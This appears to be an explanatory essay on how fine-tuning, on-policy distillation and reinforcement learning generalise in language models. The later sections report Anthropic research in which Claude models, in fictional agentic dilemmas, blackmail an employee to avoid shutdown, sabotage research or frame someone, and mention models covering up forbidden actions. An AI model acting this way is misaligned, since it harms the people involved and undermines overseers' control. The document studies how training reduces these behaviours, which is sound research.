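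Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The model then scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps, using about 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with ordinary fine-tuning alone would have taken about 2 million prompts in total. On that estimate, on-policy distillation would use one-ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. Both ratios depend on extrapolating a trend, and the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. The developers of Qwen3 had reported a similar result using measured processor time. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after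 1,800.

Unlike an expert driver's corrections, the teacher's grades may do more to prevent the first mistake than to teach recovery from it. One of the lab's examples is a question about how many whole ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan, which the student treats as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. An expert driver who finds the kart near the edge steers back to the middle, but a teacher given the first half of a bad argument may predict more of the same.

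Long tasks make this worse. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a commentary on the paper *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, explains that students soon reach states that are rare or absent in the teacher's text. Grading the student's text is meant to address this, but the commentary also reports that token-by-token grading is surprisingly brittle over long runs.

Developers have still adopted the method widely. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA trained its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers, each grading the student's own attempts. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) describes an experiment in which a student learned its teacher's shorter way of reasoning without any reward for correct answers, and performed as well as before.

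An experiment with a single prompt shows how much of a trained model's ability can come from pretraining. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the trained version as a teacher for the original. The student trained on one randomly chosen problem, the evaluation of a limit, and wrote 5,120 answers to it. Its AIME'24 score roughly matched the teacher's. The answers differ from one another, so one prompt still produces many states. But a single limit problem can't teach the algebra, geometry and number theory that AIME requires, so the original model must already have had most of this knowledge. The training must have changed how the model used it.

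### Changed card rules and compass directions

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in states that the training examples don't cover. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its internal company documents, the model's score on a general instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% ordinary chat mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as the teacher then raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

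*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models generalise after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. In the first task, a card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The training prompt said that the jack, queen and king each count as 10, while the test prompt said that they count as 11, 12 and 13. In the second task, the model had to find its way through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a version in words and a version with images.

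Both kinds of training started from the same model, which had already had some fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote an answer, a program checked it and added the result to the text, and the model could then try again. The table shows the percentage of games solved, or of single navigation steps that were correct, under the changed rules.

| Task | Before | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
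|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. The first column suggests a different description. Before fine-tuning, the model could already follow relative directions 80.8% of the time, so fine-tuning destroyed a skill it already had. Random guessing among the four relative directions would be right at about a quarter of the turns, so the score of 1.3% after fine-tuning suggests that the model kept answering in compass directions. Pretraining also almost certainly covered the common convention of counting the face cards as 11, 12 and 13. The changed rules were therefore hardly new to the model, even though the demonstrations didn't include them. This makes the experiment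 good evidence about which kind of training preserves existing abilities, but weaker evidence about which one extends a rule to situations the model has never met.

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, but the model still failed at least 85% of the card games. Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed the earlier fine-tuning to make the model's output format stable.

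The prompts in reinforcement learning also stated a single rule, yet the model didn't learn to ignore them. One possible explanation is that the model changes less because it trains on its own text. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original model and caused less forgetting. But when Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on answers the same model had written, the model still got worse at following instructions. The lab suggests that each finite batch of answers changes the model slightly, so that the stored answers no longer match what it would write, and the errors accumulate.

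### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

Lin and colleagues repeated the card experiment and added *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on 3,981 moves computed by breadth-first search, using prompts in which the four moves were named up, down, left and right. They then tested the models with other names for the moves, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As in the earlier study, success with the new names usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero.

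To find out what the models had lost, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test. Its prompt asked for moves as numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the original words. The models did about as well on this version as on the training task, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the part of the prompt that named the moves.

The models could fit the demonstrations without using the move names given in the prompt. The rule "answer up, down, left or right" and the rule "use whatever names the prompt gives" agree on all 3,981 examples, so training on those examples cannot distinguish them. The robot policies that ignored their instructions in LIBERO had the same fault, and the remedy is similar. Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the moves with four random words in every training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Success under unseen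 names rose sharply, and success in the fake test collapsed. Keeping the model close to its starting point during training also helped, but less than varying the prompts did.

Varied prompts don't teach a model to solve harder puzzles. Models trained only on correct moves in a 6 by 6 grid with one box did much worse with two boxes or a 10 by 10 grid. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations greatly improved these results, much as procedure cloning did in mazes. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, fine-tuning matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on these tasks.

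But fine-tuning had help from reinforcement learning, which Lin and colleagues first used to train another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task. They obtained the written reasoning by sampling 16 answers per problem from this model and keeping the correct ones. Their result shows that behaviour cloning can pass on a robust way of solving problems once some other process has found it. They tested only two games and left open-ended writing to future work.

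The amount of training also matters, and its effect depends on the demonstrations. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models trained on demonstrations that gave only answers, with a fixed prompt, did worse under new instructions the longer they were trained. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when the demonstrations include long written reasoning, performance on other kinds of task first drops, then recovers and finally exceeds that of the original model. A researcher who stops training early would therefore conclude that fine-tuning doesn't generalise. The recovery requires a capable enough model, since weaker ones may copy the length of the reasoning without its substance.

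*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that handle both images and text, starts from the premise that reinforcement learning generalises better and examines the training data as a possible cause. It proposes filtering the fine-tuning examples to narrow the gap. The dispute has moved from whether imitation can generalise to which demonstrations allow it to generalise.

### Showing reasons as well as actions

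In puzzles, the reasoning in a demonstration helps the model compute the move. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether reasons also help when a model already knows how to act but sometimes chooses badly. They used three fictional dilemmas in which a model works with some independence and has a chance to do something unethical. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

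Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs. Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
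| Advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

To produce the better reasoning, the researchers generated answers with an added instruction in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They removed the instruction before training. They also discarded every answer that took the unethical option, whether or not its prompt had included the instruction. Both sets therefore contained only acceptable actions and differed mainly in how the answers explained them. The pattern was similar when every set had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't account for it.

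The advice examples are the most interesting because they are the least like the test. In them, a user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without using tools or acting. A classifier that matched new states to recorded ones by surface features would find little in common between such a chat and an email agent facing shutdown. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

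Giving reasons was not enough by itself. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%, even though the unrevised answers addressed the same dilemmas. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than its presence, but the study doesn't identify which qualities matter.

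Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The company's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so its low score on the dilemmas had made it look safer than it was.

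### Changing what the model does by default

The researchers attribute the original failures to states that the demonstrations didn't cover. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so working as an agent was outside those demonstrations. They think the model fell back on pretraining, which included many stories about AI systems that turn against people. In one test of this explanation, they changed only the AI's name in the sabotage dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name Claude evidently cued the behaviour taught in safety training.

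If a model's default behaviour is the problem, developers can try to change it directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well, before any fine-tuning on chats. None of the stories was written to resemble the test dilemmas. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, a related study from May 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that first teaching a model the content of its guidelines improves how it generalises from later alignment training.

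These experiments compare versions of the same pretrained model, so they are good evidence that the added documents caused the change. They can't show that the dilemmas were new to the model. The researchers chose models pretrained before the dilemmas were published, so the models can't have memorised the test itself. But they may have read thousands of similar stories, and the researchers' own explanation depends on their having read some. The good stories may have taught a principle that the model applied to a new case, or they may have made one familiar kind of character more likely than another. Either would lower the blackmail rate, but only a learned principle would help much in a situation that resembles no story.

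Seven months later, the head of a different line of work at the same company gave a less encouraging assessment.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement from experience, not the result of a controlled experiment. It is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most obvious training set, thousands of examples of the right action, also had only a narrow effect.

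However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. The best methods also reduced these faults on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer audited conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, and going from one test of deception to another is a much smaller change than going from a chat to an email agent facing shutdown. Lindsey's concerns include failures that had no such test beforehand, such as models attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

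Lindsey also notes that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This limits what demonstrations with reasons can achieve, because fine-tuning on good explanations trains what a model writes, while something else may determine its choice. Lindsey's team therefore examines the model's internal activity directly, which could reveal cues that a policy relies on even when nobody has thought to alter them in a test.
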